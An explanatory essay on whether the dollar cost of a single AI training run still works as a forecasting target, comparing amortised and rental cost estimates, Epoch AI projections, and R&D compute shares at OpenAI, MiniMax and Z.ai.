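# Whether the cost of a single training run is still a useful target for AI forecasts

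## What a single-run dollar milestone is and how run costs are estimated

A training run is the computation that sets the parameters of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Because these runs are so expensive, AI forecasters have often used their cost as a yardstick for progress, asking in what year one run will first cost $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion. A single-run dollar milestone is a forecast target of the form "one training run costs at least $X".

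The milestone "the first run to cost $X" dates from when a leading developer typically trained one large model in one long computation and then released it. Developers now train in several phases, sometimes at several sites, and release families of related models. They use most of their research computing for work other than the run behind a release. These changes raise the question of whether the milestone still describes what frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models, do. The answer depends partly on which computing counts as part of a run and how that computing is priced.

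### The phases of making a model

Researchers begin work on a new model by training many small ones to compare designs, data mixtures and settings. They then repeat the promising experiments at larger scale to see whether the gains hold. People often call these trial runs "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases of AI models and hardware. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that some of the computing before a release goes to synthetic data, meaning text that an existing model generates for a new one to train on, and some to models that are never released.

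The next stage is pretraining, in which the model receives a huge amount of text and predicts each fragment from the ones before it. An algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to make the correct fragments more probable. After trillions of predictions, the developer has a base model. It can continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant because its training so far has not rewarded answering a question over, for example, adding a second question.

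All later training of the base model is post-training. One kind is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' requests. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Deployment follows, when customers use the finished model. Running a trained model is called inference, which happens both in deployment and in RL, where it produces the attempts to be graded.

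Denain and Wu define the final training run as the computing used to train one particular released model, from pretraining through post-training. They exclude the experiments that preceded it, and they count pretraining only once when a developer releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it.

### Where the milestone came from

By 2020 researchers had found that language models improve in a regular way as developers give them more parameters and more data, a pattern known as scaling laws. More of both means more computation, or compute, which engineers count in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). If capability rises with compute, which costs money, then the cost of the largest training run is a rough index of how far the technology has come. This measure was also practical, because developers' papers often gave enough detail for outsiders to estimate the cost.

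*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to estimate the cost of training runs. It estimated the cost of the final training run for 41 models, drawn from a database of 796 notable ones. These were the models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at the time of their release. The cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), which means it doubled about every nine months. The most expensive model was OpenAI's GPT-4, published in March 2023, at $40 million. Extending the trend from GPT-4, the paper projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, expected a run costing close to $1 billion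 as early as 2024.

The growth rate is fairly robust. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary for general readers, also gives 2.4 for a slightly larger sample of 45 models. The rate barely changes when the top three, five or twenty models are used instead of the top ten. Excluding models trained on Google's in-house chips, whose cost is harder to estimate, raises it to about 3.

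The projected date of a $1 billion run is sensitive to the growth rate, because small differences compound. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, costs reach $1 billion in March 2026 if they grow 2.9 times a year, but only in late 2027 if they grow 2.0 times a year, and these rates are the two ends of the published interval. As of July 2026, the most expensive run in a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, drawn from Epoch AI's database, had cost hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have made it about eighteen times as expensive by then. Costs on the public record are therefore behind the projection, though the record covers only some models and may be missing a more expensive run.

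### Three ways to price a run

The method that Cottier and colleagues prefer is amortised cost, which charges a run only for the part of the hardware's value that disappears while the run is using it. It begins with the purchase price of a chip, scaled up to include its share of the server (a factor of about 1.64) and of the network that links the servers (about 1.23). Chips lose value as better ones come out. The paper sets that loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip one year after it becomes available is worth about 72% of what it cost new. The run then pays for its hours:

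amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

A year has 8,760 hours, and the last two terms together come to about 0.32, the fraction of value lost annually in this approximation. Nvidia's A100, for example, sold for $15,000 in 2020. Adding its share of server and network costs brings the total to roughly $30,600, which gives $1.13 for an hour of a new chip and about 82 cents for an hour of the same chip a year later.

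The estimate also includes the cost of electricity, which depends on the chip's rated power, the share of that power it draws in practice (about 75% for Nvidia's chips), the overhead for cooling, and the local electricity price. On average across the models in the study, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of a final run, the rest of the server 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%.

The amortised cost of a training run is much lower than the price of the hardware. The hardware for GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million to buy, and a one-gigawatt data centre now costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

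A simpler method is to multiply the number of chip-hours by a cloud provider's hourly rental price. For the same set of frontier models, this gives nearly the same growth as amortisation, 2.5 times a year, but the costs are about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues regard it as an overestimate for most frontier developers, who own their chips or negotiate private terms. Because costs double every nine months on this trend, pricing by rental instead of amortisation brings the billion-dollar run forward by about nine months, with no change in the training runs themselves.

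The two methods have also started to give cost estimates that move in opposite directions for a run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Amortisation assumes that a chip loses value steadily with age, so an H100, which came out in September 2022, would by now be worth little more than a quarter of its original price. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rents had risen 40%. In September, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported a further rise from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in one month, based on figures from the computing marketplace Ornn. Buyers who could not get newer chips had apparently turned to H100s.

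Development cost is the widest measure. It covers experiments, failed attempts and evaluations as well as the final run, plus the pay of researchers and engineers. Cottier and colleagues could estimate it for only four models (OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra). Staff pay, including equity, made up 29–49% of the total, computing hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. With equity excluded, staff pay was 19–33% and hardware 61–76%. For GPT-4, the amortised hardware cost of all development was $90 million, more than double the cost of the final run.

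That $90 million estimate depends on an uncertain multiplier. It assumes that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2. This range is based on only a handful of cases. Smaller versions of GPT-3 used at least 14% of that project's compute. For BLOOM, an open model built by a large research collaboration, smaller models used about 63%. OPT's developers put their total at roughly twice the largest run. These models all date from 2022 or earlier, and none was made with the heavy reinforcement learning that is now common.

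Cost estimates can be checked against very few real bills, because developers of frontier models seldom publish both the computing they used and what they paid. The logbook for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and amortisation $0.7 million. BLOOM's final run probably cost about $1.2 million; amortisation gave a somewhat lower figure and the rental method about $2 million. These errors are tolerable, but both models were small and had unusually open developers. For any single model trained on Nvidia-type chips, Cottier and colleagues put the 90% range of an amortised estimate at 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, which for GPT-4 is $12 million to $160 million. The range is wider still for models trained on Google's own chips, which had no purchase price to work from because Google did not sell them at the time.

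### The cost formula

Most current estimates start from the amount of computation and convert it to dollars at a rental price. The equation that Denain and Wu use is:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak FLOP per second is the chip's top speed in the manufacturer's specification. Utilisation is the share of that speed achieved in training, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Multiplying by 3,600 converts the rate from seconds to hours, so the bracket gives the useful work one chip does in an hour. Dividing the run's total FLOP by it gives the number of chip-hours to pay for.

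The FLOP figure usually comes from a rule of thumb that multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens, the fragments of text the model trained on. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to calculate the correction. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. When a developer discloses neither number, estimators calculate FLOP from the number of chips and the length of the run.

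Suppose a run takes 10^26 FLOP, some three hundred times as much as GPT-3. It uses H100-class chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 35% utilisation, and each chip costs $2 an hour. Each chip then performs about 1.25 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. The run needs 80 million chip-hours, which cost $160 million and would take 50,000 chips a little over two months.

Of the inputs, only the peak speed is known with any precision. Denain and Wu allow utilisation in pretraining and fine-tuning to vary from 15% to 35% (and assume less for RL), and the hourly price from $1.50 to $3.00. Some recent prices are above that range. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 in mid-October, but the median advertised rate was $3.53. The table gives the cost of the same 10^26 FLOP run, in millions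 of dollars, at different utilisation rates and hourly prices.

| Utilisation | Chip-hours (millions) | $1.50 an hour | $2.00 | $2.74 | $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 80 | 120 | 160 | 220 | 283 |
| 25% | 112 | 169 | 225 | 308 | 397 |
| 15% | 187 | 281 | 374 | 513 | 661 |

The highest of these costs is five and a half times the lowest, for the same amount of training. Utilisation can also exceed 35%, as BLOOM's developers reached 48% on A100s. If the developer trains in an eight-bit number format called FP8, Denain and Wu raise the peak to 1.513 × 10^15, which lowers the cost of the $160 million run to $105 million at the same utilisation and price.

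With this method, whether a run has passed the billion-dollar mark can depend on which month's rental price is used. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, a run of that size costs $800 million at $2 an hour and $1.1 billion at the October price of $2.74.

### Four tests of a forecast target

A useful forecast target has to do four things, whether it is the cost of a run, a developer's yearly spending or a score on a measure of ability.

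A milestone has to be defined well enough that two people with complete access to a developer's records would agree on whether it was reached. Cost estimates for a single run already make this difficult, even before the harder cases of recent practice. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues grouped fine-tuning with experiments, outside the final run, while Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, included all post-training in the run. The difference hardly mattered while post-training was a small finishing step, but a forecaster who wrote "training run" in 2024 and wants to resolve the forecast now has to choose between these definitions.

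People outside the developer also have to be able to observe the milestone. Every forecast needs a resolution rule, which states what evidence decides whether the forecast came true, and the rule is of little use if that evidence stays in a company's accounts. If outsiders estimate by amortisation that a run cost $600 million, the error range given above means the true cost could be anywhere from $180 million to $2.4 billion, and a bet on whether the run reached $1 billion would have no clear winner.

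To be useful, a cost milestone must also predict something that matters. It might predict at least two things, capability and who can afford to take part, and these can change independently. Cottier and colleagues expected billion-dollar runs to bring rapid advances in capability, given the record of scaling so far. A high price also shuts out universities and small companies, but Denain and Wu raise a difficulty for using run cost to predict who can take part. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from the leaders may reproduce their model for a fraction of the original outlay. The final run's cost is then closer to what the follower spends than to what the leader spent.

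Lastly, the target has to stay comparable over time, so that passing it in 2027 means roughly what passing it would have meant in 2023. Dollars are a poor unit for this. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, chip performance per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023, so a billion dollars spent on chips in 2026 buys about 3.3 times the computing it did three years earlier. This mostly explains why the compute in frontier runs has grown by a factor of 5 a year and their cost by a factor of only 3.5. A shortage that raises hourly chip rents can also carry a run past a dollar threshold with no extra training in it. There is no obvious price index to correct for these changes. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that chip rents and the price of the tokens that models produce, both common gauges of demand for AI, moved in opposite directions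 during 2026.

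## The case for keeping the single-run milestone

Several publishers still track the cost of the largest run. Epoch AI estimates it, and Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024) presents an early version of those estimates as a series in constant dollars. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the most expensive run to date and plans to update the chart monthly. Part of the measure's appeal is that its history is long enough to show a trend.

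### A record that goes back to 2016

The table below lists each model that set a new record for training cost in Epoch AI's data on large models. The figures are rounded amortised costs in 2023 dollars.

| Model | What it does | Published | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google) | Translation | September 2016 | $200,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind) | The board game Go | October 2017 | $600,000 |
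| OpenAI Five | A team video game | December 2019 | $4 million |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | Language | November 2022 | $5 million |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Language and images | March 2023 | $40 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | Language | July 2024 | $50 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Language, images and speech | July 2025 | $500 million |

A cost series can put a Go program and a chatbot on one scale, although no test of ability applies to both. Over almost nine years the record cost rose by a factor of 2,500, or about 2.4 times a year, but the rise was very uneven. The record barely moved between the end of 2019 and late 2022, then rose eightfold in four months. It stalled again after GPT-4, then rose tenfold within a year. The series is therefore a better guide to growth over a decade than in any one year.

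Training compute has an even longer record. According to Epoch AI, it has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. In 2024 Epoch AI found recent growth of 4 to 5 times a year in each of four samples: all notable models, frontier models, the top language models and the top models within leading companies. It recommended that range as the starting point for forecasts, before adjusting for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

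Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) tests this kind of extrapolation. It extends the compute trend using only data up to 2022 and predicts how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average. With only data up to 2019, before GPT-3 existed, they were off by 8.5. This supports extrapolating compute over a few years, but it does not test the conversion to dollars.

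### What the current trend implies

According to Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, training compute is growing by a factor of 5 a year and training cost by a factor of 3.5. The compute figure covers frontier language models since 2020. At those rates, compute doubles about every five months and cost doubles in under seven.

The 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar accounts for nearly all of the gap between growth in training compute and growth in cost. Compute grows about fivefold a year, and dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year. The match is only approximate, because the chip figure covers the period since 2023. Epoch AI gives the compute figure a 90% interval of 4 to 6, which implies cost growth of 2.7 to 4.0 times a year.

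Even the bottom of that range is above the older rate of 2.4 times a year. The older rate uses data from 2016 onward and covers large models of every kind, including image classifiers and game-playing systems, whereas the dashboard's compute trend starts in 2020 and covers only frontier language models. Growth was faster in the later period. Cost grew about 2.9 times a year between GPT-3, at $2 million in May 2020, and Grok 4, a rate between the two published figures.

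Forecasts depend a good deal on the growth rate used. If the cost of the most expensive run grows 3.5 times a year from roughly $500 million for Grok 4 in July 2025, it would reach about $3 billion by December 2026. At 2.4 times a year, it would reach about $1.7 billion. Both figures are extrapolations, and Epoch AI's public records do not yet include a run above $1 billion. The same calculation gives the following dates for each milestone.

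| Cost of the largest run | At 3.5 times a year | At 2.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | early 2026 | spring 2026 |
| $10 billion | late 2027 | late 2028 |
| $100 billion | autumn 2029 | mid-2031 |

A forecast's starting point matters as much as its growth rate. Grok 4 came at the top of a sudden jump, so a forecast that begins there treats the whole jump as permanent. If the forecast starts instead from Llama 3.1-405B, a year earlier, growth of 3.5 times a year gives only about $1 billion for December 2026. The next large model may also need less computing than the last, as OpenAI's GPT-5 did after GPT-4.5.

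The supply of chips could also slow the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computing power used in frontier runs (measured by hardware speed, not cost) has grown about 2.4 times a year. The world's stock of Nvidia computing power has grown almost as fast, at 2.3 times a year. Developers have also increased the compute in each run by making runs longer. Once runs cannot get any longer, their compute can outgrow the supply of chips only if each run uses a larger share of that supply, and this share cannot rise forever.

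### A run as a financial commitment

A developer cannot spread a frontier run over a year on a modest cluster, as it could a thousand small experiments, because the model would be out of date before training finished. In its projection, Epoch AI assumes that the largest runs last about 100 days, based on GPT-4 and Grok 3, and estimates that the longest sensible run is about nine months.

Grok 4 shows how much hardware a large training run requires. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours. To finish in 100 days, xAI would have needed about 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's projection puts the cost of each chip, with its share of servers and networking, at $24,000 to $48,000, for a total of $2.5 billion to $4.9 billion. For comparison, the cluster that trained Grok 3 cost an estimated $4 billion. A run with an amortised cost of $500 million therefore depended on an investment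 five to ten times as large, which someone had to finance before training began. Defenders of the milestone can argue that a total of many small computing bills would not reveal this kind of commitment.

In its projection, Epoch AI measures investment in the largest run as the purchase price of the whole cluster, which was about $3 billion at the start of 2025. It considers three possible values for 2030:

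- $30 billion, if developers finish the clusters already under construction but disappointing progress discourages them from using larger ones. One cluster of 400,000 chips, due for completion in mid-2026, would cost about $17 billion.
- $200 billion in the median scenario. The researchers had first used about $300 billion, but lowered it after finding that the implied demand for electricity was too high.
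- $1 trillion, if investors become convinced that widespread automation is imminent and construction goes faster than expected.

These figures are much higher than the amortised cost of the runs. Epoch AI assumes that hardware loses 36% of its value a year, so a 100-day run uses up about a tenth of the purchase price. On that basis, the three clusters correspond to runs of about $3 billion, $20 billion and $100 billion, excluding electricity. A forecast of "a $100 billion training run by 2030" is fairly cautious if it refers to the hardware's purchase price, but matches the most extreme scenario if it refers to amortised cost.

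The financing argument has weakened for the $1 billion milestone. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a billion-dollar run would use about a tenth of one quarter's spending. A $100 billion run would still be a major commitment, equal to two and a half years of spending at that rate. Even then, investors would be financing a cluster that the developer also uses for other work before and after the run.

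### The price of competing at the frontier

Cottier and colleagues concluded that once the largest runs cost more than $1 billion, only the best-funded organisations will be able to finance them. Epoch AI's cost data fit this view. They include an image classifier that the Chinese University of Hong Kong trained in 2016 for about $600, but every model from 2024 and 2025 came from a company, in one case with a university as partner. Historically, few models have come close to the largest run of their year, with a median of three using more than a tenth of its compute.

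Denain and Wu's point about cheap imitation weakens this argument less than it seems to. A follower who skips every experiment still has to train a model, so the cost of the final run is roughly the least a new competitor must spend to match the leader by the same method. The leader's total budget would overstate that minimum.

That price falls quickly, however. Chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates cited in Epoch AI's projection put the algorithmic gain at 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. If the two gains multiply, the cost of matching a given model falls by a factor of 2.7 to 7.9 each year, and a $500 million model could be matched a year later for between $63 million and $190 million. The cost of the largest run is therefore a much greater barrier to organisations that want to be at the frontier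 now than to those content to be a year behind.

### Rules that apply to individual models

Some laws impose duties on developers once a model's training compute passes a threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. A regulator planning for such a law needs to know how many models it will cover. The regulator can't work that out from forecasts of a developer's total spending, because the same budget could pay for one very large model or twenty smaller ones.

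Epoch AI's projection starts from the largest run. Its first step is to estimate that run's compute:

compute of the largest run = hardware investment × useful FLOP per second per dollar × length of the run

For example, $3 billion would buy about 83,000 H100s at $36,000 each. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

The second step is to estimate how the other models of that year compare with the largest one. For this the researchers use the pattern from 2010 to 2024, in which a few models sat near the top and many used far less compute. They adjust the pattern for the number of models they expect near the frontier. Finally, they project the total number of notable models, draw that many at random from the adjusted pattern, and count how many exceed each threshold. (A model is "notable" if, for instance, it is widely used, highly cited or the best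 of its kind.)

In the median scenario, the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP rises from 10 by 2026 to 235 by 2030. The 2030 count is 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. But 10^26 FLOP would be an ordinary amount of compute by 2030, so the count would depend more on how many models developers release, and how compute is spread among them, than on investment in the largest run. Investment matters more for thresholds close to the frontier. The first model above 10^28 FLOP arrives in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median one and 2029 in the conservative one.

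The projection counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, for example, count as one because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. A regulator who treats every released version as a separate model would count more models. These thresholds are set in FLOP, so the argument from regulation supports forecasting the compute of individual runs more directly than forecasting their cost in dollars.

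### How much error the milestone can tolerate

Even a carefully studied training run can have an uncertain cost. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost $490 million, and got the same figure whether it priced the chips by rental, at about $2 a chip-hour, or by amortisation. This agreement does little to check the largest source of error, because both methods use the same 246 million chip-hours, which the researchers inferred from xAI's often vague public statements.

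The previous section's calculation started from the run's FLOP, assumed 35% utilisation, and gave $800 million at a similar rental price. The difference comes from utilisation. For 246 million chip-hours to be enough for the run, the H100s must have averaged about 57% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or 29% of their higher top speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

Defenders of the milestone can reply that a threefold error in a cost estimate matters little when each milestone is ten times larger than the last. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of less than about 3.2 (the square root of ten) is still closer, as a ratio, to the correct milestone than to the next one. If costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, milestones are 22 months apart, and a threefold error moves each date by less than 11 months. If costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, milestones are 32 months apart, and the same error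 moves each date by 15 months. That is accurate enough to judge whether to expect $10 billion runs in this decade or the next.

Cost estimates are not accurate enough to settle whether a training run has reached a milestone. If they can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, an estimate between about $330 million and $3 billion leaves open whether a run reached $1 billion. An estimate between $3.3 billion and $30 billion leaves the same doubt about the next milestone, $10 billion. These ranges cover 95% of the distance between milestones on a logarithmic scale, so if the cost of the most expensive run grew at a steady rate, estimates of it would fall in one of these ranges about 95% of the time. Even if errors never exceeded a factor of two, the result would be in doubt 60% of the time.

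The reply also fails when people mean different things by cost. Buying GPT-4's hardware cost about twenty times the amortised cost of its final run, a gap of more than one milestone. And the reply depends on costs continuing to rise quickly. In Epoch AI's median scenario, investment in the largest run grows by only 20% a year after 2030. If run costs grew at that rate, a threefold error would move the date of a milestone by six years.

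## The case for forecasting a developer's total compute spending

Most of a developer's research computing happens outside the final training run, so a forecaster could predict one of two larger amounts instead of the run's cost. The first is R&D compute, which is all the computing a developer uses to create models, including final runs. The second is total compute spending, which also includes the inference that serves customers.

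### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI first estimated what share of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs. It started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors that September. According to those reports, the year's computing costs were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research figure amortised over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which would make the full cost of 2024's research compute $2 billion. It then added training and research, because outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates them, and got a total of $5 billion for R&D compute.

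Final training runs accounted for roughly $500 million of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or 9.6%. This share changes little under different assumptions about amortisation. Spreading research costs over three years would raise R&D compute to $6 billion and lower the share to 8%, while counting only the $1 billion charged in 2024 would raise the share to 12%. The estimate's reliance on investor documents is a greater weakness, because they included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI checked the documents against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its widely reported losses, and found the totals plausible.

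Epoch AI reached the $500 million by estimating the cost of the models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. This window starts a quarter after the spending period because models come out after they are trained. For most of the models, Epoch AI estimated FLOP and converted the result to dollars. For GPT-4.5, it had better evidence about the cluster, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour per chip. The geometric means of those ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give $390 million.

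On these figures, GPT-4.5 accounts for about four-fifths of what OpenAI spent on final runs. If OpenAI had released it a few weeks later, in April 2025, the model would have fallen outside the window, and final runs' share of the year's R&D budget would have dropped to about 2%, even though the budget itself would have been the same. This is a good argument for forecasting the budget, but it also makes a single year's share unreliable for converting between budgets and the cost of runs.

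### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on R&D compute in the documents for their January 2026 share listings in Hong Kong. They have also published most of their models, so outsiders can estimate what the final training runs cost. Denain and Wu used these figures to see whether OpenAI was unusual.

The documents did not cover the whole of 2025, so Denain and Wu used the latest four quarters available for each company. They compared that spending with the models released in the twelve months starting one quarter later, as Epoch AI had done for OpenAI.

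| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Releases counted | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–December 2024 | $5 billion | April 2024–March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | January–December 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | October 2024–September 2025 | 12.3% |

In dollars, final runs came to about $32 million at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai.

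Several inputs to these estimates are uncertain, so Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation. They drew 50,000 random combinations of utilisation, hourly chip price and (for models whose developers had disclosed too little) training FLOP, and calculated the cost for each. In each draw, they applied the same utilisation and price to all of a company's models, reasoning that both mostly reflect market conditions at the time. This makes the results less certain than separate draws would, because errors in the hourly price raise or lower every model's cost together instead of partly cancelling out.

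The R&D totals are what companies actually paid, but Denain and Wu price the final runs at assumed rental rates. If a company negotiated lower rates, the calculation overstates its final runs' share of the total.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator. MiniMax did not disclose enough for a precise estimate, so Denain and Wu put the cost of its final run at a median of $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of the company's 2025 revenue. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, almost the same as Z.ai's, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%.

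The 12.2% is too low, however, because the calculation excludes Hailuo's final training runs but still counts the research for them in the total. If a third of MiniMax's R&D compute had gone to video, final runs would make up about 18% of the R&D compute for its other models.

Both R&D totals may be too low. Z.ai's covers only computing bought from other companies and leaves out hardware it owned, so its true share is probably below 12.3%. For MiniMax, a separate Epoch AI breakdown gives $142 million for January to September 2025, which can't be reconciled with $141 million for the twelve months ending on the same date. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax's share is also below 22.6%.

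### Shares of dollars and shares of computation

All three percentages are shares of spending. Denain and Wu warn that shares of FLOP would be different, because experiments generally use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail, and researchers stop to fix errors, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final run.

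If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, final runs would account for 17.5% of OpenAI's R&D computation instead of 9.6%, and 37% of MiniMax's instead of 22.6%. For final runs to make up most of the computation at OpenAI, experiments would have to be less than a ninth as efficient as final runs, which is hard to believe. At MiniMax, less than a third as efficient would be enough. The finding that final runs use less than half of the FLOP is therefore more secure for OpenAI than for MiniMax.

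### What a billion-dollar run implies

If final training runs take the same share of R&D compute spending as they do at OpenAI, $1 billion of final runs corresponds to about $10.4 billion of R&D compute. The total is $8.1 billion at Z.ai's share and $4.4 billion at MiniMax's. Two forecasters who agree that a $1 billion run will happen next year could therefore still disagree by more than a factor of two about the R&D compute spending behind it.

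These conversions treat the $1 billion as a company's total for all its final runs that year. A single run of that size would usually mean a bigger budget, because the company would be training other models too. GPT-4.5 cost $390 million, about 8% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. If a $1 billion run made up the same share, the budget would be nearly $13 billion.

All of these totals are well above the $2.2 billion implied by Cottier and colleagues' median multiplier for development. Part of the gap exists because their multiplier covers the experiments for one model, while a company's R&D compute spending also covers basic research, abandoned models and early work on later generations. The cost of this other work is hard to assign to any one run, which is another reason to forecast the company's compute budget directly.

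### Whether followers need fewer experiments

Denain and Wu describe followers imitating leaders at low cost, which could happen in several ways. A follower can learn which ideas work from published papers and industry rumours. It can also study how a leading model behaves and infer how its developer built it, or train on that model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Even knowing that something is possible narrows the search. If followers save on experiments in these ways, they should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than leaders do.

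MiniMax fits this prediction. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models in a distillation campaign. Z.ai does not fit, because it is also behind the frontier but its share is close to OpenAI's. Z.ai may also have learned from Claude. Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but the model could have picked this up from AI-written text on the web. Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive.

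Comparing three companies could not settle the question, even with better data. OpenAI's R&D budget was 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of being behind and being small. The companies also make different products, and most of MiniMax's apparent advantage comes from one video model whose cost is uncertain by a factor of ten. A better test would include several leaders and several followers over a few years, so that the timing of one release would not determine a company's share.

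If followers do save on experiments, total spending is a poor way to compare companies. A follower that put the same share of its R&D budget into final runs as MiniMax could pay for $1 billion of them with less than half the budget needed by a leader with OpenAI's share. The difference between their budgets would then exaggerate the difference between their models.

### Research compute and the pace of progress

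A forecast is more useful if its target helps to cause the thing people care about. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason to think R&D compute does. Better algorithms come from trying ideas and keeping the ones that work. Researchers supply the ideas and write the code, and R&D compute runs the tests. Each is of little use without the other. Tadepalli expresses this with a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

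software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If the amount of labour, including work done by AI, stayed the same, quadrupling R&D compute would make progress 1.9 times as fast, and increasing it tenfold would make progress 2.8 times as fast.

Tadepalli uses the formula to reinterpret a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. But if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their additional ideas. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share to less than half.

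The formula is a modelling choice, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on it. The formula supports forecasting R&D compute over the cost of the final run, because most experiments happen outside that run. It also implies that a spending forecast can tell us only so much, since the same budget would produce faster progress at a company with more or better research labour. And it does not count the computing that serves customers, so it supports forecasting R&D compute rather than the whole budget.

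### What the companies spend

The record of total spending is short but detailed. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Anthropic's spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold a year at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

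Anthropic's figures now come from the prospectus for its share offering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives the second quarter, and *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor research firm Sacra, gives the third. The table combines these figures with revenue for the same quarters, in billions of dollars.

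| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 2.0 | 1.4 | $0.68 |
| January–March 2026 | 3.4 | 4.7 | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | 5.6 | 11.6 | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | 9.9 | 17.0 | $1.72 |

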